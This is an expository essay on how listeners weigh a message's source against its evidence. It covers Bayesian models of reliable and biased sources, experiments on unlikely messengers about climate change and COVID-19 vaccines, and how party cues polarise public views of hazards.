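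A disaster warning meets several of the conditions that give the source more influence. Suppose residents of a riverside town receive the text message "Severe flooding expected." Few of them can check the forecast, the message contains no argument, and they have to decide what to do while they can still see who sent it. They would probably respond very differently to the weather service than to an unknown number, although past false alarms might weaken the weather service's advantage.

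A warning has to inform people as well as persuade them. Residents who fully believe a vague flood warning from the weather service still don't know whether their own street will flood, how long they have or where to go. "The river will reach Mill Street by 6 p.m.; go to the school on the hill" answers those questions, and anyone on Mill Street can check it by looking at the river. A more trusted sender would make the vague warning more believable but no easier to act on.

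## How should a reasonable listener weigh the source against the evidence?

"Severe flooding expected" means the same thing whether it comes from the weather service or from an unknown number, but residents would be sensible to treat the two messages differently. Yet guides to critical thinking list the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the claim, as a fallacy. Experiments on persuasion measure how much people rely on the source, but not how much they should.

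### When it is rational to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that nobody can avoid relying on experts. Hardwig believed, without having the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer, and could imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief but not for all of them. In Hardwig's view, a person can still have good reasons for a belief if they have good reasons to think somebody else has the evidence. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

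Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. In papers like this, many authors don't know where a given number came from.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. A villager who asks who paid the toxicologist is not committing a fallacy, because the villager has no better way to check her work.

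Hardwig thinks that when experts disagree, the layperson should defer to the best of them if there is some way to rank them. Otherwise the layperson has to suspend judgement or choose on a basis that is not rational.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
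- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of them, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice who cannot follow the toxicology in a debate may still notice that one toxicologist answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that the speaker is a skilled debater.

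Goldman points out that a novice can use track records to judge experts, because many claims that are hard for a novice to check when they are made become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Track records are more useful for judging weather forecasters than toxicologists, whose warnings about cancer may take thirty years to prove right or wrong.

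Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show that a source's interests matter. In that study, 38% of the papers sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study the more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that money distorted the results. But a novice who knows only who funded a study has some reason to give less weight to a company's favourable conclusions.

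Agreement among experts counts for less if they are not independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. If a hundred chemists have each looked into the same toxicologist's work and decided to rely on her, their choice is some evidence that she is good.

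It may take expertise to read these signs correctly. A novice can easily mistake an empty rebuttal for a real one, or an industry front group for a research institute. A listener can therefore use the signs to judge which expert is more likely to be right, but not to be certain.

### A source that is right some of the time

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, shows how much evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand and how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the theorem to speakers, using a model similar to one in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In this model, the listener has only a source's report of the evidence, and the source may be unreliable.

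A simple version needs two numbers. With probability *r*, the source tracks the truth, saying "danger" when there is danger and "safe" when there is not. Otherwise its statement has nothing to do with the truth, and it says "danger" with probability *a*. This gives:

probability of a warning if there is danger = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

probability of a warning if there is no danger = (1 − *r*) × *a*

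Suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance that a pesticide residue in baby food is dangerous. A consumer magazine, which the parent thinks is as likely to track the truth as not (*r* = 0.5) and which leans neither way (*a* = 0.5), says that it is. The magazine would print this warning 75% of the time if the residue were dangerous and 25% of the time if it were safe. The parent's belief should become:

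(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.25, or 25%

So far we have assumed that a reliable magazine always reports the truth. More realistically, it would be reporting a laboratory test that is sometimes wrong. The table shows what the parent should believe after reading that the test found danger.

| Accuracy of the test | Fully reliable source | Source with *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
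| Right 90% of the time | 50% | 21% |
| Right 99% of the time | 92% | 25% |
| Always right | 100% | 25% |

Improving the test from 90% to 99% accuracy adds 42 percentage points to the listener's confidence when the source is fully reliable, but only about 4 when it is not. The strength of the evidence and the reliability of the source multiply each other, so a weakness in one limits the effect of the other. Hahn and colleagues write that a partly reliable source can change beliefs "only so far", however strong its evidence.

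Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by having 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics. In one dialogue, a speaker claimed that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other person should be, from 0 to 10. The reported statistics imply that the better source added about 2.9 points and the stronger evidence about 1.8. The stronger evidence added more when it came from the better source (roughly 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 from the weaker source), as the model predicts.

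A second experiment, with 120 undergraduates, used advertisements for an energy drink and measured changes in the students' own beliefs. A consumer watchdog was more persuasive than a junk email when the argument relied on praise from athletes. The source made no significant difference when the argument cited scientific tests or had almost no content. Hahn and colleagues consider these results compatible with their account, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

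### Why a reluctant witness is worth more

The parent might hear the same warning from the pesticide's manufacturer, which rarely admits any danger (*a* = 0.05), or from a campaign group that sees danger nearly everywhere (*a* = 0.95). Suppose both are as likely as the magazine to track the truth (*r* = 0.5).

| Source | *a* | Belief in danger after "danger" | Belief in danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
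| Manufacturer | 0.05 | 70% | 5% |
| Consumer magazine | 0.5 | 25% | 4% |
| Campaign group | 0.95 | 19% | 0.5% |

The manufacturer's warning is strong evidence of danger because the company would rarely warn about a safe residue. It would issue a warning 52.5% of the time if the residue were dangerous and 2.5% of the time if it were safe, so a warning is 21 times as likely when the residue is dangerous. The campaign group would issue one 97.5% of the time if the residue were dangerous and 47.5% of the time if it were safe, so its warning is only about twice as likely when the residue is dangerous. The campaign group is the best source of reassurance because it would rarely call a dangerous residue safe.

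Reliability and bias are separate qualities. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined expertise as the perceived correlation between a source's reports and what later turns out to be true, and bias as whatever makes the reports err in one direction. A river gauge that always reads half a metre too high is biased, but it is still useful to anyone who knows to subtract the half metre.

The example also supports Goldman's doubts about judging a claim by how many people endorse it. Four campaign groups that reached their views independently would together raise the parent's belief to 66%, less than the 70% that the manufacturer achieves alone. If three of them had copied the fourth, the parent's belief would stay at the 19% that one group produces.

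But the warning must really go against the speaker's interest. A manufacturer whose patent on an old pesticide has just expired may be glad to call it dangerous if the company has a new one to sell. In that case, *a* is closer to the campaign group's value than to 0.05. Anyone who hears an oil company warn about the climate, or an AI company warn about AI, has to ask first what the company stands to gain.

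### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

A source can be biased because it has a distorted view of the facts or because it is unwilling to report them. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called these knowledge bias and reporting bias in a 1978 experiment. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how participants read about a town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

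Some participants learned that the lawyer had previously been linked to either environmental or industrial interests. If the links were environmental, they thought the lawyer was sincere but likely to have a one-sided view of the issue. Some were also told who was in the audience. If it consisted of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism, participants thought the lawyer was telling the audience what it wanted to hear, and doubted the lawyer's sincerity. In both cases the speech was less persuasive than when the lawyer spoke against the expected bias.

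In the model, either bias raises *a* if it makes the source lean towards alarm and lowers *a* if it makes the source lean towards reassurance. But the two biases call for different remedies. If a reactor engineer keeps quiet about a fault for fear of the managers, a confidential interview would help. If the engineer has seen only the company's favourable data, the interview will produce the same reassurance.

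Other experiments also found that speakers gain by contradicting expectations. In the best-known one, by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was persuasive when arguing for stronger courts but not when arguing for weaker ones. Wood reports that such speakers were generally more persuasive and seemed more honest, expert and impartial. The effect did not always appear, though, and few researchers had checked what participants expected the speaker to say.

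Koeske and Crano (1968) compared speakers who said what people expected of them with a speaker people had no expectations about. The predictable speakers lost a little credibility but were just as persuasive. This roughly fits the parent's case, where the campaign group's warning counts for only slightly less than the magazine's (19% against 25%) and the manufacturer's counts for far more than either. Campaigners who recruit unlikely messengers are relying on the large gain from a warning like the manufacturer's.

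### Do people discount a vested interest?

People's belief in a finding should fall less when the person disputing it has something to gain. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested this in three experiments with 320 people in total. Participants read 16 short news articles about real scientific findings on neutral topics, such as how high a species of swift flies on moonlit nights. In every article, a second scientist called the finding debatable. The articles varied in whether this scientist worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job with a company the finding could hurt.

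In all three experiments, people believed the finding less when the dissenter was an expert in the field, by 0.32, 0.14 and 0.24 standard deviations. The vested interest affected belief only in the first experiment, among Australian psychology students, by 0.21 standard deviations.

The third experiment also measured trust in the dissenter, which fell from 4.95 to 3.96 out of 10 when the dissenter had a vested interest. People therefore noticed the interest, but it did not significantly change their average belief in the finding. Belief was lower when an expert dissenter had a vested interest, the opposite of what the model implies. That result was barely statistically significant and could be due to chance.

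The dissenter's interest may have made little difference partly because the dissent was weak. Calling a finding "debatable" gives no reason to doubt it, and if a message's strength and its source's reliability multiply, the source of such a weak message should matter little. But the dissenter's expertise did make a difference to the same weak message, so people seem to have given too little weight to the interest. Some of the interests were also ambiguous, since a scientist who favours a rival theory has a motive to object but may also know the subject well.

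### Agreement as a sign of reliability

People often judge a source by whether it agrees with them, as the European shoppers did when they rated the sources of leaflets on genetically modified food. Under the model, this is reasonable up to a point. When the consumer magazine warns the parent about the residue, the parent should also reconsider the magazine. A source that says something improbable is probably mistaken, so the parent's estimate of the chance that the magazine was tracking the truth should fall from 50% to 17%. For another parent, who was already 90% sure of the danger, it should rise from 50% to 64%, so the same article can reasonably lower one reader's trust in the magazine and raise another's.

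The same calculation may explain why speakers seem more honest when they contradict expectations. After the manufacturer's warning, the first parent's estimate of the chance that the company was tracking the truth should rise from 50% to 67%, even though the warning had seemed unlikely.

This has limits. Wood proposed that listeners would see bias in any message very far from their own view, even if the speaker had no apparent motive. The model can account for that too. A parent who put the danger at 0.1% before the manufacturer's warning should raise that to only 2% afterward, and should conclude that the company has almost certainly made a mistake.

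Listeners go wrong if they count their disagreement twice. The first parent's 10% starting belief already includes their doubts about the warning. If the parent lowers their trust in the magazine to 17% because of what it said, then uses that lower figure to judge the same warning, their belief in the danger rises only to 13% instead of 25%. Someone who does this with every warning will hardly ever learn from a source that disagrees with them.

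The sleeper effect departs from the model in a different way. *Pravda* did not become more reliable in the four weeks after Hovland and Weiss's students read it, so the students had no good reason to agree with it more.

Such failures are easy to explain away by assuming that listeners had unusual views of the source, because almost any response looks rational if one can choose the listener's *r* and *a* afterwards. In a classic type of experiment, people watch a researcher draw coloured poker chips from a bag and estimate which colour is more common in it. They usually change their estimates less than Bayes' theorem requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may simply not have trusted the researcher, and they note that researchers typically did fix the draws in advance. This explanation may well be right, but a fair test has to measure what people think of a source before they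 hear its message.

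## Do unlikely messengers persuade people across party lines?

Most Americans do not expect a Republican senator to call for action on climate change, so a senator who does may convince them that the evidence is strong, just as a manufacturer might by warning about its own pesticide. Campaigners therefore look for unlikely messengers, speakers whose message goes against what the audience assumes to be their interest or their group's position.

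But surprise is only one possible reason the senator might persuade a Republican voter. The voter may trust a fellow Republican to share their values. Or the voter may already have been worried about the climate, and may take the speech as a sign that a good Republican can say so. These explanations lead to different predictions about who should change their mind.

| Reason the senator persuades | Republican voters | Democratic voters |
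|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Persuaded | Persuaded |
| Shared identity | Persuaded | Less persuaded than by a Democrat |
| Permission | Persuaded, if the senator speaks for the party | Unaffected |

### Republicans who accept climate science

In an experiment described in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018), the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs had 1,338 online workers read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. For one group, the article ended there. For the others, it added the same correction, a statement of the consensus attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

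Republicans and independents were most persuaded by the Republican politicians. The difference was largest on how serious climate change is, where Republican politicians had up to 15% more influence than scientists. Democrats also agreed with climate science more when a Republican made the correction than when a Democrat did. This favours surprise as the explanation, because Democrats do not share the speaker's party or need its permission to accept climate science. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs add that Republicans may take a risk by making such statements, which makes the statements more convincing.

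Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, or roughly 65 in each group. Comparisons between groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and statistically significant results from them tend to overestimate the effect. Benegal and Scruggs measured opinions straight after the reading, so their study doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Benegal told Michigan Public (2018) that corrections from scientists also generally worked on Republicans and independents, but less well.

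Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, added military leaders to the comparison. They gave 1,850 online workers an appeal for renewable energy that stressed either the environmental or the national security dangers of climate change. They attributed the appeal to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no specific source, which made ten groups of about 185 people.

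Military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whichever appeal they signed. Their signatures on the security appeal did not increase support for renewable energy laws or belief that climate change is happening. Ordinary expertise seems to explain this better than surprise or shared identity, since people believed military leaders about security and little else. The security appeal did worse when climate scientists signed it than when it had no source. Readers became less supportive of the laws and less sure that climate change was happening, perhaps because they thought the scientists were speaking outside their field.

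Republican leaders had some success persuading Republican readers. Republicans who read the environmental appeal signed by these leaders saw a greater threat to the environment and were more likely to think that scientists agree. When the leaders signed the security appeal, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale. Democratic leaders had the opposite effect, and Republicans who read their environmental appeal became more likely to call climate change a hoax.

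Each of these results is uncertain on its own. With seven outcomes and eight combinations of source and appeal, Bolsen and colleagues made 56 comparisons in the whole sample. Chance alone would produce five or six significant results at the lenient threshold they sometimes use (*p* = 0.10), and they report at least thirteen, so some of the effects are probably real, but it is hard to know which. They left how long the effects last to future research.

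### Climate messengers outside the laboratory

Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative messengers in a real advertising campaign. They showed online videos for a month in 2019 in randomly chosen zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta, according to The Journalist's Resource. The speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. Keys talked about military bases threatened by rising seas. People in the chosen zip codes received about seven videos on average.

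Afterwards, the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in zip codes without the videos. The table gives the percentage of Republicans who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Videos | No videos |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 40% | 33% |
| Humans cause it | 29% | 19% |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% |

The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* gives the last difference as 11 points instead of 16. Either would be large for an advertising campaign, but the survey included only 540 Republicans, so each difference has a margin of error of at least 7 or 8 points. The comparison group saw no videos, so the trial measured the effect of the whole campaign. The same facts from an unknown narrator might have worked equally well. According to Grist, an environmental news site, the campaign aimed its videos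 at conservatives with middling views on climate change, who should be easier to persuade than committed sceptics. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted.

A later campaign did not have the same success. Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate*, studied postcards from an established non-profit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change. The messages drew on earlier survey experiments, but they did not change key attitudes to climate change. The same postcards did change attitudes in a survey, but only when participants had to pay attention to them. In another real campaign, adding an eye-catching scratch-off panel made no difference. People at home, unlike participants in an experiment, can throw a postcard away without reading it.

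Short messages about the climate generally have small effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little by party, which is some evidence against the idea that each party needs its own kind of message.

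Partisan messengers have also failed in survey experiments. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) covered climate change, vaccines and the threat from COVID-19. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus worked no better than ordinary corrections, even when politicians from the reader's own party endorsed them.

### Trump and the COVID-19 vaccines

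During the pandemic, researchers could study a much more powerful messenger, the Republican leader Donald Trump. He had recommended the COVID-19 vaccine, and Republicans had become the Americans most reluctant to take it. Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed each of 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either an endorsement from Trump, one from Joe Biden or unrelated material. Intentions to get the vaccine were 7.0% higher after Trump's endorsement than after Biden's, and 5.7% higher than after the unrelated material.

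Of the three explanations, permission fits this result best. James Druckman, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021) that respondents followed the Republican endorsement "because they would do what they were told". But people are not always good at explaining their own choices, and Trump was a fellow Republican as well as a leader. Surprise probably contributed less, because although the recommendation went against the mood of many Republican voters, it was hardly against Trump's interest. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* notes that he also claimed credit for the vaccine in the Fox News interview in which he recommended it.

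Other researchers found less benefit, or harm. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments in which respondents read a description of a vaccine, with or without a sentence saying who endorsed it. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, an endorsement from Trump, then president, lowered the share of people who intended to get one by 9.2 percentage points. It discouraged Democrats more than it encouraged strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

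By the following April, even Fauci's endorsement no longer helped among people who were still unvaccinated. Biden's endorsement lowered their intention to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9, and both Democrats and Republicans in this group reacted badly. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that these Democrats had weak ties to their party, or took any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. People who would have listened to Biden or Fauci had perhaps already been vaccinated.

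Plain information affected the two parties more evenly. In 2022, a short text about an expected winter surge and the protection boosters give raised intentions to get a booster by more than eight points, with similar increases in both parties. Not every such text worked, but none widened the gap between the parties.

*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy*, an April 2021 trial by Baxter-King and colleagues, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. It attributes better results elsewhere partly to timing, since some earlier studies asked about a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020, when opinions were less fixed. Timing cannot fully explain the difference, because Pink and colleagues also studied people who had turned down, or not yet taken, a real vaccine. Their participants saw much more of Trump than the single sentence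 Baxter-King and colleagues used.

### An advertisement in a thousand counties

Unlike these experiments, which all measured intentions, *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counted vaccinations. In October 2021, the researchers spent just under $100,000 to show YouTube viewers a 27-second video built around Trump's recommendation of vaccination on Fox News. The video ran in 1,014 randomly selected counties with low vaccination rates and reached about 6 million people.

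Trump was a sensible choice of messenger. In a survey that summer, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community. In the spring, 35% had that much confidence in their doctor. Some of the drop may be because people who trusted their doctors had since been vaccinated and were no longer in the unvaccinated group.

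Larsen and colleagues estimate that the video led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. They cite a Swedish trial in which cash payments worked, but at $24 or more per vaccination. The estimate for the video is very uncertain, with a 95% margin of error from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. It passes even a lenient test of significance only because the researchers ruled out in advance the possibility that the video reduced vaccinations, and it fails that test when larger counties are given more weight. The estimate also looks high, because it implies one extra vaccination for every 58 people reached, and only 12% of viewers watched the video to the end.

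The video's estimated effect came almost entirely from the half of the counties where Trump's share of the 2016 vote was below 69.4%, and it was close to zero in the other half. Larsen and colleagues think that neighbours' hostility to vaccines may have cancelled out the message in the most conservative places. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the unlikely messenger mattered, because they did not test the video against one with a different speaker.

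### A Christian scientist

The cleanest test of shared identity, *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021), used the same speaker for all participants. In it, 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians watched Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, answer questions about the vaccines. Half of them also learned that Collins was a Christian, heard him declare his trust in Jesus, and read that many doctors are religious.

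On a 100-point scale, the religious details raised the belief that Collins shared the participants' values by 14.2 points and trust in him by 8.4. The intention to get vaccinated rose by 1.5 points (0.2 to 2.7 allowing for the margin of error). The TCC model predicts increases in all three, and the effects on trust and intention were larger among more religious participants. But intention rose much less than trust, at least straight away.

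Chu and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis that shared values drove the effect. They estimate that shared values raised intentions by 3.4 points, more than twice the actual increase. The religious details may also have put some people off, offsetting part of the gain. Or the analysis may have mistaken effect for cause, since people who were warming to the vaccine may have been more willing to say that Collins shared their values, as the associationist view would suggest.

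Doctors can be effective even when they are not unlikely messengers. In the Czech Republic, Bartoš and colleagues found that about 90% of doctors trusted the vaccines, while people most often guessed 50%. Telling people the true figure increased vaccination, and the difference lasted throughout the nine-month study. Breza and colleagues (2021) paid for Facebook advertisements in which American doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home over Thanksgiving and Christmas. COVID-19 infections were later 3.5% lower in the zip codes that received the advertisements. Neither trial compared doctors with another messenger, and the Czech trial gave people a surprising fact as well as a trusted source.

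### What defectors lose

Benegal and Scruggs could attribute a statement about climate science to any Republican, but real politicians have to decide whether to make one. Inglis lost a Republican primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change, and The Monkey Cage cites his defeat as an example of how speaking out can hurt a politician. Trump had far more authority, but crowds of his supporters booed when he recommended vaccines or boosters at events in late 2021. Larsen and colleagues note that he had done little to publicise his support for the vaccines since leaving office.

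Politicians with the most influence over their party have the most to lose by contradicting it, so campaigners often have to rely on people who have already left or been pushed out. Inglis had lost his seat and Keys had retired from the Air Force before they appeared in Goldberg's videos. Republican voters may no longer see such a person as one of them, in which case the advantages of shared identity and permission disappear. Surprise fades too, because people come to expect the message from a politician who has spent ten years campaigning for climate action. Experiments can't detect these effects if they introduce a Republican leader's defection for the first time and don't measure what readers think of the leader afterwards.

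Some voters may harden their position instead of abandoning the speaker. Zhou (2016) found that appeals for action on climate change could make Republicans less supportive of such action. The effects were two to three times larger among those with a strong interest in politics, about a third of Republicans. According to the 2026 review *Vaccine communication*, getting vaccinated became a way of showing one's politics in some settings during the pandemic. In such settings, a voter who follows a defector risks losing some standing, as the defector does.

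Surprise also decreases as permission increases. The first senator to disagree with the party is surprising but cannot speak for it. Once forty senators have disagreed, a voter can safely side with them, but it is no longer surprising when another senator does the same.

Party members may come to see a position as acceptable when they learn that ordinary members hold it, even if no leader endorses it. In an experiment described in SciCommBites' *Americans Want Climate Policy*, Lyons and Hasell (2024) told Republicans that more than half of their fellow Republicans supported climate policies. The participants' own support rose, but only briefly, and no politician had to risk a primary challenge by endorsing the policies.

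## How do party leaders divide the public over a hazard?

A Republican who calls for action on climate change is an unlikely messenger only because most Republican leaders have opposed such action. Environmental policy used to divide the parties much less. In 1990, the House of Representatives passed a package of clean air measures by 401 votes to 25. One of its sponsors was Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, tossed a snowball on the Senate floor to ridicule fears of global warming. In a Gallup survey some weeks later, 89% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime (Guber, 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*).

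Political scientists attribute much of this change to party cues. A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands that people use to guide their own position. For example, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites Hill and Huber's 2019 finding that people who learn how each party voted on a bill in Congress move towards their own party's side.

The division usually begins among politicians, who may disagree about the cost of a remedy before they disagree about the hazard. Between 1990 and 1997, conservatives fought the treaty on greenhouse gases that became the Kyoto Protocol, and Guber writes that they questioned both its economic impact and the science behind it. News organisations report such disputes, so people learn about the hazard and the parties' positions together. Supporters who follow politics closely then adopt their party's position. Eventually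 others can tell which side a person is on from their opinion of the hazard, and changing that opinion can feel like changing sides.

According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, educated people are better at recognising party cues and defending their side's position. When party leaders openly disagree, Republicans and Democrats with college degrees therefore tend to disagree more than those without, which is the opposite of what the deficit model would predict.

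Following a party can be a reasonable way for voters to judge a hazard they cannot assess themselves, but it misleads them if the politicians chose their position for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### How climate change became a party issue

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of Americans' concern from 2002 to 2010. According to Gallup figures quoted by The Journalist's Resource, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010.

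Politicians' behaviour and the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Statements by Democrats in Congress were associated with more concern, and Republican votes against environmental measures with less. News coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and publicising the science had very little.

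The nine years of data contain only 36 quarters, a small sample for comparing so many influences. When Brulle and colleagues allowed for the previous quarter's level of concern, none of the influences remained statistically significant. They cite methodological research to argue that this adjustment can hide real effects in data like theirs. Politicians may also talk more about the climate when voters are already worried about it.

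*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides better evidence that politicians influenced voters. In the 1990s, before the news media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Later, following the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of scepticism among conservatives. If conservative values alone had produced the scepticism, attentive conservatives should have been sceptical from the start.

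Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' doubts about man-made warming and liberals' belief in it. Following the news had no influence on conservatives' doubts about evolution, so party leaders do not produce every dispute over science. A survey experiment likewise suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a similar change in Congress would not reduce doubts about evolution.

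Republican voters may have been following their own leaders, reacting against Democratic ones, or both. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, stress the reaction against Democrats, whose messages were common in climate news. They compared nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism rose and fell with party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to get better evidence of whether the messages caused the scepticism. Inhofe's snowball speech fits their account, because in it he recalled that his family had once built an igloo and named it after Al Gore, the Democratic former vice president who campaigned on climate change.

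Brulle and colleagues found that Democrats' statements were associated with more public concern, but they measured concern across the country as a whole. Suppose speeches by Democrats raise the share of Democrats who are worried by 10 percentage points and lower the share of Republicans who are worried by 4. If the parties are the same size, national concern rises by 3 points and the gap between the parties grows by 14. A party leader who warns about a real hazard can therefore raise national concern while dividing the public.

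### COVID-19 in divided and united countries

With COVID-19, the division took months instead of decades. Green and colleagues (2020) analysed tweets about the virus by members of Congress. Democrats were more likely to mention threats to public health and American workers, and Republicans were more likely to mention China, businesses and opening the economy, as described in *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*. Green and colleagues could identify the author's party from a tweet's content 76% of the time.

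By May 2020, voters were also divided by party. In polls cited in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus, and 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately.

However, voters did not take up everything their leaders stressed. *Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers more than 300,000 tweets from January to October 2020, shows that vaccine development was one of Republican legislators' main themes. Republican voters later became the most reluctant to be vaccinated.

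Where people lived may explain some of the gap in May, since the first wave hit some places much harder than others. But in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) controlled for local politics and many other differences and still found that ideology predicted beliefs about treatments, even among critical care physicians. The division was related to which partisan cable news people preferred but not to how much scientific research they had seen.

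Canadian party leaders did not divide over COVID-19. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about the virus that members of the three main national parties posted in the first three months of 2020. All three parties emphasised social distancing and hygiene, and no tweet suggested that concern about the virus was exaggerated. Studies comparing Canada with the United States found a partisan split in public attitudes only in the United States.

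A large experiment indicates that Americans are not unusually loyal to their parties. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (Flores et al., 2022) covered 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers attributed the same policies to politicians of the left or right, to a coalition of both, or to non-partisan experts. People supported a policy more when it came from their own side's politicians than from the other side's. Policies from experts and coalitions had broader support, and Americans were not exceptionally divided. People in many countries will apparently follow opposing cues if they receive them, and Canadians received few in early 2020.

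### Linking a hazard to an old quarrel

A hazard can also divide people because of the groups and issues they associate with it. The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, and American politicians argued over whether schools should require it for girls. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) studied how 1,538 Americans with different cultural values judged the vaccine's risks and benefits. Some participants favoured traditional hierarchies and self-reliance, while others favoured equality and collective responsibility.

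Reading balanced arguments for and against the vaccine pushed these groups further apart. The gap grew further when the arguments came from invented experts whose apparent values matched the side they took. It shrank when each expert took the side people did not expect.

The HPV dispute already involved parties and values when Kahan and colleagues ran that experiment. For *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2017), Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues chose Zika, a virus that spreads mainly through mosquitoes and can cause birth defects. Americans had not yet divided over it, and people who read neutral information about it did not divide along cultural lines. Cultural groups had opposing emotional reactions to the virus when the text linked it to global warming, and those reactions reversed when the text linked it to illegal immigration.

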